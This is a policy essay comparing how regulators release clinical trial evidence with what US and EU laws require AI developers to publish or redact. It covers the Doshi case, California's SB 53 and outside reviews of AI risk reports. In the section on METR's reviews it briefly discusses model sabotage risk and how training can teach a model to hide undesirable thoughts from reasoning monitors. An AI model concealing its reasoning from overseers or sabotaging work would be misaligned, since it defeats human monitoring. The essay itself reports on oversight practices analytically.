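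An agreement can also impose duties on researchers. The Yale Open Data Access Project (YODA), which gives researchers access to trial data, says its terms may require them to publish their findings in a peer-reviewed journal and to report unexpected safety problems to the authorities immediately.

Because no contract prevents every breach, the FDA could keep the data on a secure server, where researchers could run their analyses but not take away the complete dataset.

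### A researcher who would not sign

Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, refused a much stricter agreement in Canada. In 2014 the Canadian parliament had passed Vanessa's Law after a long campaign by the father of a 15-year-old girl who died of a heart attack in 2000 after taking the prescription drug Prepulsid. The law allowed the health minister to disclose confidential information to certain people, and allowed the government to make regulations to release trial information to the public. By the summer of 2018 the government had published only a draft of the regulations.

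Doshi used the existing route to ask Health Canada for unpublished information on three human papillomavirus vaccines and the influenza drugs Tamiflu and Relenza. Health Canada would provide it only if he signed an agreement not to share or publish it. When he refused to sign, Health Canada rejected his requests, and he went to court.

He won in the Federal Court in July 2018 (*Doshi v. Canada (Attorney General)*, 2018). The judge, Sébastien Grammond, found that Health Canada's use of the new power contradicted the purpose of Vanessa's Law, which was to make clinical trials more transparent. Health Canada had applied a blanket policy instead of weighing the circumstances of the request, although parliament had declined to make all such disclosures confidential. It had also ignored Doshi's constitutional right to freedom of expression. Grammond ordered Health Canada to hand over the information.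 According to *Precedent pushing practice* (Doshi, 2018), the order covered complete trial reports and all the electronic datasets, including individual participants' records.

Grammond accepted that Health Canada could require a confidentiality agreement for some disclosures, as long as it considered each case. He also relied on the government's plans, reasoning that by announcing the draft regulations, it had in effect accepted that "there is no legitimate interest in keeping the results of clinical trials private" (quoted in the law firm Bereskin & Parr's note *Health Canada Ordered to Release Clinical Trial Information to Researcher*). A court in a country without such a law or such plans might decide differently. And because Health Canada had wanted to stop Doshi from publishing the information at all, we can learn little from the case about an agreement that lets a researcher publish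 her findings but not the patient records.

### Canada's public-release rules

The Canadian government adopted the regulations in March 2019 (*Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations (Public Release of Clinical Information)*, Canada Gazette, 2019). Health Canada's *Disclosure of Confidential Business Information under Paragraph 21.1(3)(c)* states that clinical information in an application for a drug or medical device stops being confidential once the agency has made its final decision. Egilman and colleagues describe two exceptions, both of which the company must justify: clinical information that it did not use to support the proposed use of the product, and descriptions of tests or methods that only it uses.

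Anyone in the world can read Health Canada's published documents without registering. People can also request files on older products, and Health Canada posts the released files for everyone.

The exceptions are narrow, but Health Canada does not release individual patient data under these rules. Health Canada's *Public Release of Clinical Information* lists independent re-analysis as a benefit of access, but researchers can do only part of it without the patient records. Grammond had thought there was no reason to keep the reports and data from Doshi because they would soon be public anyway, but that turned out to be wrong for the patient records. Health Canada says the older power no longer applies to clinical information covered by the new rules, so it is unclear whether another researcher could still get patient records by Doshi's route.

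Canada's system works well for trial reports. Egilman and colleagues, including Morten and Kapczynski, asked all three regulators for the records behind the hepatitis C drugs Sovaldi and Harvoni.

| | EMA | Health Canada | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the last documents | 968 days | 155 days (Harvoni) and 351 days (Sovaldi) | 918 days, after appeals and court filings |
| Average length of 16 reports that all three released | 179 pages | 464 pages | 473 pages |
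| Individual patient data | None | None | Some, heavily redacted |

The team looked at only one pair of drugs and counted pages without comparing their content. Health Canada also blacked out the narratives of deaths and serious adverse events to protect patients, the same fault researchers found in many of the EMA's packages.

The team also compared what the EMA and Health Canada had released on daratumumab, a cancer drug. The EMA had published 28 documents and Health Canada 29, in the same categories and with comparable, minimal redactions. The two agencies had done nearly the same work, and their pilot of joint reviews is meant to avoid this duplication. The pilot doesn't change access to patient records, the most sensitive data, because neither agency publishes them.

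### What companies send to researchers

No US or EU regulation requires companies to share individual patient data, so researchers depend mainly on the companies' voluntary programmes. Early approval rates were high. *Disclosure of individual patient data* (2016), a consultancy paper, cites one count in which a portal used by drug companies approved 36 of 39 requests, and another in which three programmes approved 154 of 166. But researchers can't tell from an approval what the data package will contain.

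In February 2022, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues requested the data from 91 trials of cancer medicines to compare benefits and side effects by race and sex, as they report in *Heterogeneity and Utility of Pharmaceutical Company Sharing of Individual-Participant Data Packages* (2023). The companies had confirmed that all 91 trials were eligible for sharing. A year later, the researchers had packages from 70 trials with more than 45,000 patients, after a median wait of 123 days. Many packages lacked something the analysis needed.

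| Type of data | Packages with redactions | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 18 of 70 (26%) | Overall survival in 6 packages, survival without progression or recurrence in 6, and some details of adverse events in 12 |
| Characteristics to compare | 11 of 70 (16%) | Race in 5 packages and part of the data on race in another 5, and sex in 1 |
| Characteristics to adjust for | 19 of 70 (27%) | Some detail on age in 18 packages, weight in 10, and general fitness in 2 |

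In addition, 20 packages came without the clinical study report. Every package was still useful for at least part of the planned analysis.

In 12 packages, the companies had removed rare adverse events or the specific medical terms for them, even though limiting access to a few researchers is supposed to make it safe to leave detail in. The EMA normally expects companies to keep the names of side effects even in public reports. A researcher who had gone through a company's approval process could therefore learn less about a side effect than a member of the public who read the trial report.

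The companies refused access to the other 21 trials. They objected to the statistical plan for seven, and for four they said the analysis would repeat what was already public. They made these 11 decisions without an independent panel. For eight more trials, they said that regulatory work was continuing, or that they shared the rights to the data or had sold them. They gave no reason for the remaining two.

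Two companies showed that better sharing is possible. Each received requests for more than five trials and provided all of them, with every key variable intact. Hopkins and colleagues think that independent panels probably contributed to this. Overall access was worse than the 70 packages suggest, though, because the team had started with 203 trials, of which only 91 were eligible, and it obtained data from 34% of the original list. The findings also come from one research proposal, and companies may have been unusually cautious with it because race and sex can help to identify patients.

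The study tests a system in which companies control access. Its results are a reason to take seriously the part of Morten and Kapczynski's proposal that would give the regulator control instead.

### The EMA's postponed second phase

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) planned to publish individual patient data in the second phase of Policy 0070. A decade after the agency adopted the policy, its *Application of EMA's transparency principles to the clinical study data proof-of-concept pilot* (2024) still described this phase as something the agency would consider later, and gave no reason.

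There are several obvious obstacles. The agency suspended even the first phase for most medicines between 2018 and 2023 because it lacked staff. Patient records give many details about every participant, so they are much harder to anonymise than reports. They are also awkward to analyse, because companies have generally sent them to the agency as PDF listings at the back of a trial report.

In the EMA's pilot, companies submit patient records as structured electronic files so that the agency can analyse the data itself instead of relying on the company's analysis. The EMA hopes this will improve its assessments and perhaps speed up some approvals. It does not publish the files.

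The Access to Documents Regulation still applies to patient data that the EMA holds. The agency refuses requests for the data while it is assessing the medicine. Afterwards it considers each request individually, gives the company five working days to justify any redactions, and anonymises the data before release. It says it already releases patient listings regularly in this way. A researcher in the EU can therefore obtain some patient-level data without signing an agreement, although the agency does not promise to supply the pilot's electronic files in a form she could analyse.

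The same right limits how much detail she can get. When the EMA releases a document on request, it cannot make the recipient agree to keep it secret, so it has to anonymise the data as if anyone might read them. Morten and Kapczynski say that such agreements are also incompatible with freedom of information requests under US law, so they want a separate system for sensitive data.

### What a reader gains and gives up by signing

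A researcher who signs an agreement can expect more detail, and patients get a promise that nobody will try to identify them. Whether this is better than open publication depends on the material. Doshi and Jefferson (2017), in *Disclose Data Publicly, without Restriction*, object to "gates, barriers and committees" between readers and the aggregate reports on drugs they use. Morten and Kapczynski agree that trial reports should be open to everyone. Requiring an agreement for those reports would restrict access to what the EMA and Health Canada already publish. An agreement may be worth the restrictions for patient records, because the realistic alternative is often a heavily redacted file or none at all.

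An access agreement can take away a researcher's right to publish. Under Health Canada's terms, Doshi could have studied the trials but could not have shown anyone the evidence for his conclusions. The agreements that Morten and Kapczynski recommend let researchers publish their findings and may even require them to.

It would still be hard for others to check those findings. Suppose a researcher counts 12 heart attacks in a trial where the company counted seven, because the two classified some episodes of chest pain differently. She can publish her total and her method, but a sceptical reader would want to see the five disputed cases. Supporters of agreements can reply that the reader may apply for the same data, and that a secure server would ensure both worked from the same files. That is a fair answer if the second application succeeds and doesn't take too long. In the cancer study, researchers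 typically waited four months.

Researchers also lose some independence, because the data holder sees their plans and can refuse them. Roche asked the Tamiflu reviewers for their analysis plan, received it, and still withheld the reports. Having an independent panel decide would reduce this problem. Letting the regulator decide would be of limited help, because a researcher may want the data in order to show that the regulator was wrong. In 2005, for example, outside experts helped prevent FDA approval of the diabetes drug muraglitazar by pointing out a heart risk that the agency had missed. An agency that runs such a system should have a short list of permitted reasons for refusal, and applicants should be able to appeal to someone else.

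The terms of an access agreement can shut out useful critics. YODA's possible conditions include a ban on using data "in pursuit of litigation". Yet Morten and Kapczynski themselves say that outside experts learned of the evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks only through litigation. Their example of a legitimate purpose is a meta-analysis for a medical journal, which suits an academic better than a journalist such as Seife.

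## What AI developers must publish and may withhold

AI developers do not need approval to release a general-purpose model in the United States or the EU, unlike drug companies, which need it before they sell a medicine. Frontier AI developers publish their own accounts of their tests, often in a long document called a system card. This used to be voluntary, but California has required some publication since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The EU has developers report to a public authority, mostly in confidence.

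### California's redaction rule

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which the act calls large frontier developers.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. When it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of those risks, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

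The developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of the redactions in the published version and justify them, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but it does not have to send it to the state, and the act does not assign any authority to review redactions.

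Readers in California therefore get the kind of justification that the EMA withholds from readers of trial reports, but without a check like the EMA's. SB 53 does not specify how much a developer must explain, so a developer might think a few words about trade secrets are enough. The act also has no equivalent of the EU rule that an overriding public interest can outweigh commercial confidentiality.

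The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. He could presumably argue that a document with unnecessary redactions does not comply, and the five-year rule preserves the evidence. But he would first need a reason to suspect a problem. An employee might give him one, since the act protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to him.

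The redaction rule also has a large gap, because the transparency report only has to contain summaries. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into ten simulated computer networks, and the model succeeds in three. If the developer publishes a table of the results and blacks out one column, it has to describe and justify the redaction. But if it only writes that the model succeeded in a minority of tests, it has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to explain what it left out. A vague summary can also be true, so the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't necessarily prevent it.

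Developers give some evidence only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, within 15 days. The legislature exempted both kinds of report from the state's public records law on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Researchers cannot request the reports themselves, unlike drug trial reports, which they can request from the EMA.

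### New York and Illinois

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went further. According to the law firm note *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), it would have required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, hire an independent auditor every year, and publish the auditor's report with appropriate redactions.

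Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated an amendment with lawmakers that removed both duties. She signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the legal note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original provisions with a text close to California's. The law firm Morrison Foerster also points to this alignment in the title of its note, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. From 1 January 2027, developers may redact on the same grounds as in California, must describe and justify redactions in the same way, and must keep the unredacted information for the same five years.

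New York has a new office within its Department of Financial Services to implement the act. Developers must report critical incidents to it within 72 hours, and courts can fine large developers up to $3 million for repeat violations. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including one that developers send it their frameworks, which could restore part of what the amendment removed. The act does not specify whether those copies would be complete or redacted, and the office could check redactions only if it received complete copies.

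Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, allows redactions on the same grounds as California's law and likewise requires developers to justify them and keep the full information. The act takes effect in 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

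The large developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the published documents. The developer may protect its secrets by making the auditor read documents on the developer's premises, restricting note-taking and copying, and requiring confidentiality.

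The auditor has to assess whether the developer has complied with the section of the act that contains both the publication duties and the redaction rule, so the audit should cover whether the redactions were necessary and whether the developer justified them properly. No other American law in this group gives an outsider that task. It is unknown how thoroughly auditors will do it, since they could easily treat redactions as a minor part of a general compliance audit.

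The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The developer redacts the report, so it may black out part of a criticism of its own redactions if one of the permitted grounds applies. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted copy, and the developer may keep the permitted redactions even when they ask for access to the report. Yet the act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom of information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one in some cases.

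### What goes to the EU's AI Office

The EU collects more evidence than the American states but requires developers to publish less of it. Since August 2025 the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has required developers of general-purpose AI models to document how they trained and tested their models. They must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Some developers of open-source models are exempt. The main document developers must publish is a summary of their training content, which reveals little about safety.

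Developers of the most capable models have further duties. They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they could pose to society as a whole, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how they can meet these obligations. Under its chapter on safety and security, a company that signs the code sends the AI Office two main documents:

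- a framework, which sets out how the company manages severe risks across its models;
- a model report, which describes one model, the assessment of its risks and the safeguards the company has applied.

The model report has to be complete unless national security law requires a redaction. The public may see only a summary of either document, and only if and as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The company prepares this summary and may remove sensitive commercial information and details whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards, but it has to include a high-level description of the results and the safeguards. The code has no procedure for the AI Office to approve the removals line by line.

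The AI Office has both versions, so it could still compare them. An official who thought a summary concealed something important would at least know what it was. In California, the authorities would first have to obtain the full text.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who applies the act, to keep what they learn confidential. It protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. It also protects inspections, investigations and audits, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. Authorities may ask only for strictly necessary data and must delete it once they no longer need it.

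Despite these rules, the files remain subject to the Access to Documents Regulation. It covers documents the Commission has received as well as those it has written, and the AI Office is part of the Commission, so anyone may request a model report. The Commission could refuse under the exception for commercial interests that the drug companies relied on, or under another that protects inspections, investigations and audits. An overriding public interest in disclosure can outweigh either of these exceptions but not the one for public security, which would matter for evidence about weapons or cyberattacks.

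It is harder to say whether the Commission could refuse all model reports as a class. It could argue that Article 78 restricts access in the same way as the competition rules that led the courts to presume cartel files confidential. It could add that it supervises a model for as long as the model is on the market, whereas the assessment of Translarna had ended before anyone requested the report. A requester could answer that officials' duty of confidentiality does not make every page of a report confidential, and that EU judges interpret presumptions narrowly. The courts do not appear to have ruled yet on a request for a model report. If they rejected a presumption, the developer would have to explain what harm disclosing particular passages would cause, as PTC had to. Even then, a request would fail if the AI Office had already deleted the document.

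### Who checks a redaction

The table compares these rules with the EMA's for published trial reports.

| Rule | What the authority receives | What the public receives | Who checks what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Confidential incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The developer's framework and transparency reports, with its redactions | Nobody routinely, though the Attorney General can sue over a document that does not comply |
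| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same, plus anything the new office requires by rule | Much the same | Nobody routinely, unless the office creates a procedure |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Much the same, plus the redacted audit report | An auditor whom the developer hires and who can read the full text |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The framework and the model report, normally complete | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risks | The AI Office can compare the versions but has no set procedure for doing so |
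| EMA, Policy 0070 | The full trial reports | The reports with redactions | The EMA, before publication |

California's approach most resembles that of the EU's trial database, except that the authorities there also receive the complete documents.

### What outside reviewers have seen

Most governments and researchers depend on what developers choose to tell them. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a gap between what AI companies know about their systems and what everyone else knows. The companies often share little, especially before a release, and give both commercial and safety reasons. The report warns that this makes it harder for outsiders to help manage the risks.

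Some developers have let a few outsiders see more. The best-documented examples involve METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. It publishes its conclusions with some account of the evidence it had to leave out.

In 2025 METR evaluated an OpenAI model, apparently GPT-5, and published a report after a review that led to several cuts. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later wrote in an online discussion that the cuts included details of a checklist on which METR had based part of its assessment, longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and background to an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered such a review reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as robust, formal oversight. Readers have his general description of the missing text, but nobody independent of METR and OpenAI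 has confirmed that it was unimportant.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave METR a larger role later that year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in harmful ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that it was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR.

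On 20 August METR received a draft with the proposed redactions, and it also had the complete text. Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on both the redactions and the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers how much Anthropic had removed, whether its published reasons were sound, whether it had struck a fair balance with the public's interest in transparency, and whether the redacted text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

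Anthropic made relatively small redactions and marked each one where it occurred. The redactions covered technical details of how it filtered data and trained its models, differences between generations of models, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic withheld this information because of the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR agreed that the redacted text fell into these categories and that publishing it would do little for transparency or safety, or would even do harm.

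METR did object to the removal of one piece of reasoning. Anthropic had used confidential information to rule out dramatic differences in ability between certain models, and METR needed that information to judge whether the report's conclusions applied to all of them. It recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. The final report discloses that Anthropic shared an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for the newer model, along with some details about another model. METR thought it was appropriate to redact the estimate itself, but it could not directly verify the figure.

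The review also found a problem unrelated to redactions. Developers can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, but this works less well if training has taught the model to keep undesirable thoughts out of that text. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who only compared the redacted and complete versions would probably have missed this, because both relied on the earlier belief.

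METR was in a similar position to Emily O'Reilly when she compared the two versions of the Humira reports, but it held no public office. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist, and was able to interview only one employee to check them. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication. METR understood that this was to prevent leaks, and reports that Anthropic changed nothing. It could publicly criticise a redaction as long as it did not reveal the confidential information, but Anthropic made the final decision.

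METR made some criticisms the following year, when it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. Anthropic had sent one version on 11 February 2026 and another on 3 March, and METR (2026) published a review of each. The later review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), describes five redactions, each explained in a footnote. Anthropic said that four were to protect intellectual property and one was for public safety.

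METR found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. This distinction could matter in California, where a developer may redact a legally required document to protect a trade secret but not merely because a passage is commercially sensitive. METR would have labelled the fifth redaction as operational security as well as public safety. It thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding, but that the company could have released part of one with little downside.

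Much of what METR learned was never in the report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not assess whether each answer should have been public. Some answers changed METR's conclusions on individual points. For example, METR had wanted further analysis of why the new model refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research. It dropped this objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause, but readers cannot see the explanation.

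Another of Anthropic's February 2026 reports had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. One section argued that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), this section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research, and a survey of how staff used the model.

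METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were not detailed enough. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

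## Which lessons hold for AI evidence and which do not

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to decide what evidence an AI developer should have to show, and to whom. Most start from trade secret law, and one group starts from drug trials.

### Who should see the evidence, and who should rule on secrecy

A developer would give up least if it only had to show its evidence to a public authority in confidence. Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that the EU's AI Act fails to distinguish this from publication. He objects that officials may ask only for strictly necessary information, while a company can often block them merely by asserting a trade secret. He would give the company 30 days to substantiate its claim. If it failed, the authority would automatically get access in a secure setting. He also wants expert panels to help officials, much as specialist committees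 advise the EMA.

This would bring AI regulators closer to the EMA's position, but it would not help anyone else. If two regulators disagreed, as the FDA and the EMA did over Tamiflu, outsiders would still have little way to tell which was right.

Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, want an authority to rule on what the public may see as well. They rely on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 judgment about a credit-scoring company that had cited trade secrets when someone asked how it used their data. The Court of Justice held that the company had to give the disputed information at least to a court or authority, which would decide case by case how much to disclose. In *Antea Polska* (2022), a case about public contracts, the court had already said that authorities may not simply accept a bidder's claim of secrecy. Even if the claim is valid,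 they must disclose the essential content in neutral form as far as possible.

Margoni and King apply this reasoning to the summaries of training content that the AI Act requires. The developer would have to prove each claim of secrecy, and the AI Office would give a reasoned decision that courts could review. A public register would list the decisions in anonymised form, to discourage excessive claims. The procedure resembles the one in Policy 0070, but the register would correct one of that policy's faults, which is that the EMA does not tell readers why it allowed a redaction.

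A duty to disclose safety test results needs a further argument, though. Margoni and King base the duty to disclose on people's need for information to exercise their legal rights. A copyright holder, for example, may want to know whether a developer used her work. Someone who wants to read the results of a biological weapons test usually has no such right to enforce, so a legislature would probably have to create a duty to disclose them.

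Kilic (2024), in *Into Uncharted Waters*, argues that trade secrets law overprotects source code, algorithms and training data, and that it needs public-interest exceptions like those that limit other intellectual property rights. She points out that the TRIPS agreement does not classify undisclosed information as property and only requires governments to provide remedies against dishonest commercial practices. This seems to leave room for such exceptions. Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, oppose broad exceptions because they expect them to be uncertain, over-inclusive and ineffective. They would rather involve third parties and stewards of the public interest in decisions about transparency.

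Experience with drug submissions gives some support to Keller and Aplin's doubts. EU judges have been reluctant to find an overriding public interest in disclosure, while the EMA has had more success with a specific list of what it expects to publish.

*Researcher Access to Social Media Data* (Morten, Nicholas and Viljoen, 2024) has the fullest comparison between drug trials and technology companies, though it is about social media and not frontier AI. The comparison starts with a 2007 US law that made companies share summary results and some information about their methods on a public website. The drug lobby warned that compulsory sharing would discourage innovation, but Morten and colleagues say that no real harm to privacy or incentives has followed. They say about 75 to 80% of applicable trial results are reported, according to The Regulatory Review's *Navigating the Challenges of Publicizing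 Social Media Data*. This is encouraging evidence about summaries, but it doesn't show what would happen if companies had to publish far more detail.

Morten and colleagues recommend different rules for three kinds of data: summary results, metadata about how a company produced them, and records of individuals. In an AI evaluation, these correspond roughly to the scores, the description of the test, and the transcripts of the model's attempts. Morten and colleagues consider most trial metadata safe to publish, but an AI developer's description of its methods needs more care because it can contain training secrets or show how to get dangerous help from a model.

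### Publication as the default

The EMA's experience supports publication by default. The agency has accepted few commercial redactions, and there is still no well-known case of a rival using a published report to win approval. Morten and colleagues add that the benefits of research are unpredictable, so nobody can list in advance what outsiders will need. Before reading the reports, the Tamiflu reviewers probably would not have known to ask how investigators classified pneumonia.

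Data exclusivity preserves much of a trial report's value to a drug company after publication, but AI developers have no equivalent protection. If a developer publishes a method that makes its models more capable, a competitor can start using it the next day. A legislature could grant an exclusive period for published methods, but it would be hard to enforce because an AI developer can train a model without telling anyone where its methods came from. A generic drug maker, by contrast, has to tell the regulator whose data it relies on.

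The lack of exclusivity matters less for test results than for training methods. A competitor cannot use another company's scores to show that its own model is safe, so it gains little by reading them. Margoni and King make a similar distinction for training data. They doubt that a large collection of text from the open web is a trade secret, but think the instructions for selecting it could be.

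The default therefore carries over well to results and testing methods, but less well to training methods. Safeguards fall in between. If competitors copy a better way to stop a model from helping with a weapon, the developer loses an advantage but the public is safer. The EMA faces a similar conflict over abandoned drug candidates.

### A specific reason for each redaction

A reviewer can test a specific reason for a redaction, and in the first year of Policy 0070 the EMA rejected most of the redactions that companies proposed.

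AI developers have voluntarily moved some way towards this. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) opens with a notice that the internal version contains more detail on sensitive matters, such as proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses. Readers cannot tell from this general notice which reason applies to which gap. The EMA would also reject the last reason on its own, because being unfinished does not make an analysis a commercial secret.

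Anthropic goes further in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. It promises to disclose every redaction in the public version of its risk reports and aims to justify each one briefly, but warns that many justifications will be very high-level.

A reviewer would find an AI developer's reasons for redaction harder to check than a drug company's. The EMA can search textbooks, guidelines and trial registries to find out whether a laboratory method is standard. Frontier developers do not publish much of their research, so a reviewer may be unable to tell whether a training method is new or whether every competitor already uses it. An organisation that reviews several developers might know, but its confidentiality agreements could prevent it from saying.

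### A reviewer who holds the full text

Emily O'Reilly and METR had both seen the complete reports they reviewed, so they could say that a redaction mattered without revealing what it covered.

The EMA has the full text because a company must submit it to sell a new medicine through the EU procedure. This gives the agency great power over the company, but the gaps in the EMA's Tamiflu files suggest that the agency still has to ask for the right documents.

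Most AI laws do not make developers give an authority a comparable file as a condition of release, so much outside review still depends on the developer's own policy. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the redactions prevent readers from meaningfully judging whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can decide that a report meets the second condition. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the policy, calls the model requirement a very high bar.

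If a review takes place, the terms are fairly good. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and sees everything except what the company must withhold to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. The reviewer has 30 days to comment publicly, including on whether the redactions are reasonable, but cannot overrule Anthropic. Read literally, the policy also does not require a review when a report leaves out important evidence without redacting anything. METR found this kind of omission in the February 2026 section on automated research.

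Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review even when the two conditions are not met. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the company's August report.

An international scientific panel would be in a weaker position than the EMA, because it could not keep a model off the market. Unless governments gave it legal powers, it would depend on the goodwill of the companies it studied. Morten and colleagues describe a case in which social scientists depended on Facebook in this way. In 2018 researchers at Harvard announced Social Science One, a partnership with the company. Facebook delivered only a fraction of the promised data, and its technical privacy protections made some of what it delivered useless for research. The researchers did not know that nearly half of the data were missing, because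 they had no overall figures to check them against. The funders and academic partners eventually withdrew.

Two years later, researchers at New York University built a browser extension to collect political advertisements from Facebook without the company's consent. They had outsiders check the extension's security and privacy. Facebook suspended their access within months, saying it wanted to protect people's privacy.

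Goodwill sometimes works better than this. Anthropic corrected parts of its 2025 report after METR asked questions. But a company that invites a reviewer has probably decided that it can accept the findings, so a panel might learn most from the developers it is least worried about. The panel could put some pressure on the others by publishing what it asked for and who refused. The FDAAA Trials Tracker, a website run by researchers at Oxford, does this for US trials with missing results. Morten and colleagues judge that such naming and shaming has a modest but meaningful effect.

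Publishing results without the companies' names would not hide much, though a panel might also try this to win cooperation. If the panel says a result came from one of six developers, a reader who guesses has a one in six chance of being right. That risk, 0.17, is nearly twice the EMA's limit of 0.09 for the risk of identifying a patient. Anyone who knows the developers' models could probably do better than guess.

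### A fixed date of release

The first CTIS rules set time limits on deferral to ensure that even the protocols of abandoned products would be published. But such limits are only useful if the agency meets them. Egilman and colleagues found that in the policy's early years the EMA took nearly a year longer to publish reports than Health Canada, which typically needed about five months.

AI developers replace their models so quickly that even five months can be too long to wait for evidence. Anthropic promises a new risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Its August 2026 report covered the situation as of 15 July, and thezvi remarked that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. If a developer could wait 30 months, like the sponsor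 of an early drug trial, it could publish five to ten risk reports on newer models before anyone saw the evidence for the first one.

Readers need the main evidence by the time the developer releases the model. Only the passages that the developer has redacted should come later. Commercial secrets in AI may lose their value quickly, so the developer could often disclose them after a year or two. But the developer should not automatically have to disclose them when it retires the model, because its next model may use the same training method.

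Setting an end date for a redaction works less well for dangerous information. A developer can describe a flaw in its safeguards once the flaw is fixed, but a recipe for a toxin stays dangerous after the model that wrote it is retired. Someone would have to set a date to review the recipe's redaction, without promising to lift the redaction then.

### A standard report format

Clinical study reports follow an international template, so an experienced reader knows where to look and can see what is missing. But the template does not guarantee a complete report. Egilman and colleagues cite a study that examined 78 reports and found that the protocol and other key appendices were frequently missing.

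AI developers have no equivalent that they all use. Anthropic lists what its own risk reports must contain, including test results, safeguards and an overall judgement of the risk, but other developers can organise theirs differently. This makes even simple figures hard to compare. Suppose that a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a task. One developer reports 20%. Another gives the model ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

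**1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89**

The second developer could therefore report 89% for an equally capable model. Both figures are correct, but a reader can't interpret them without knowing the number of attempts.

A useful template would have developers report the test plan as it stood before the results came in, the exact version of the model, the tools it could use, the number of attempts, and every result, including those from abandoned tests. It would not have to prescribe the tests, which developers have to change as models improve. The template for drug trials does not prescribe which outcomes a company must measure either.

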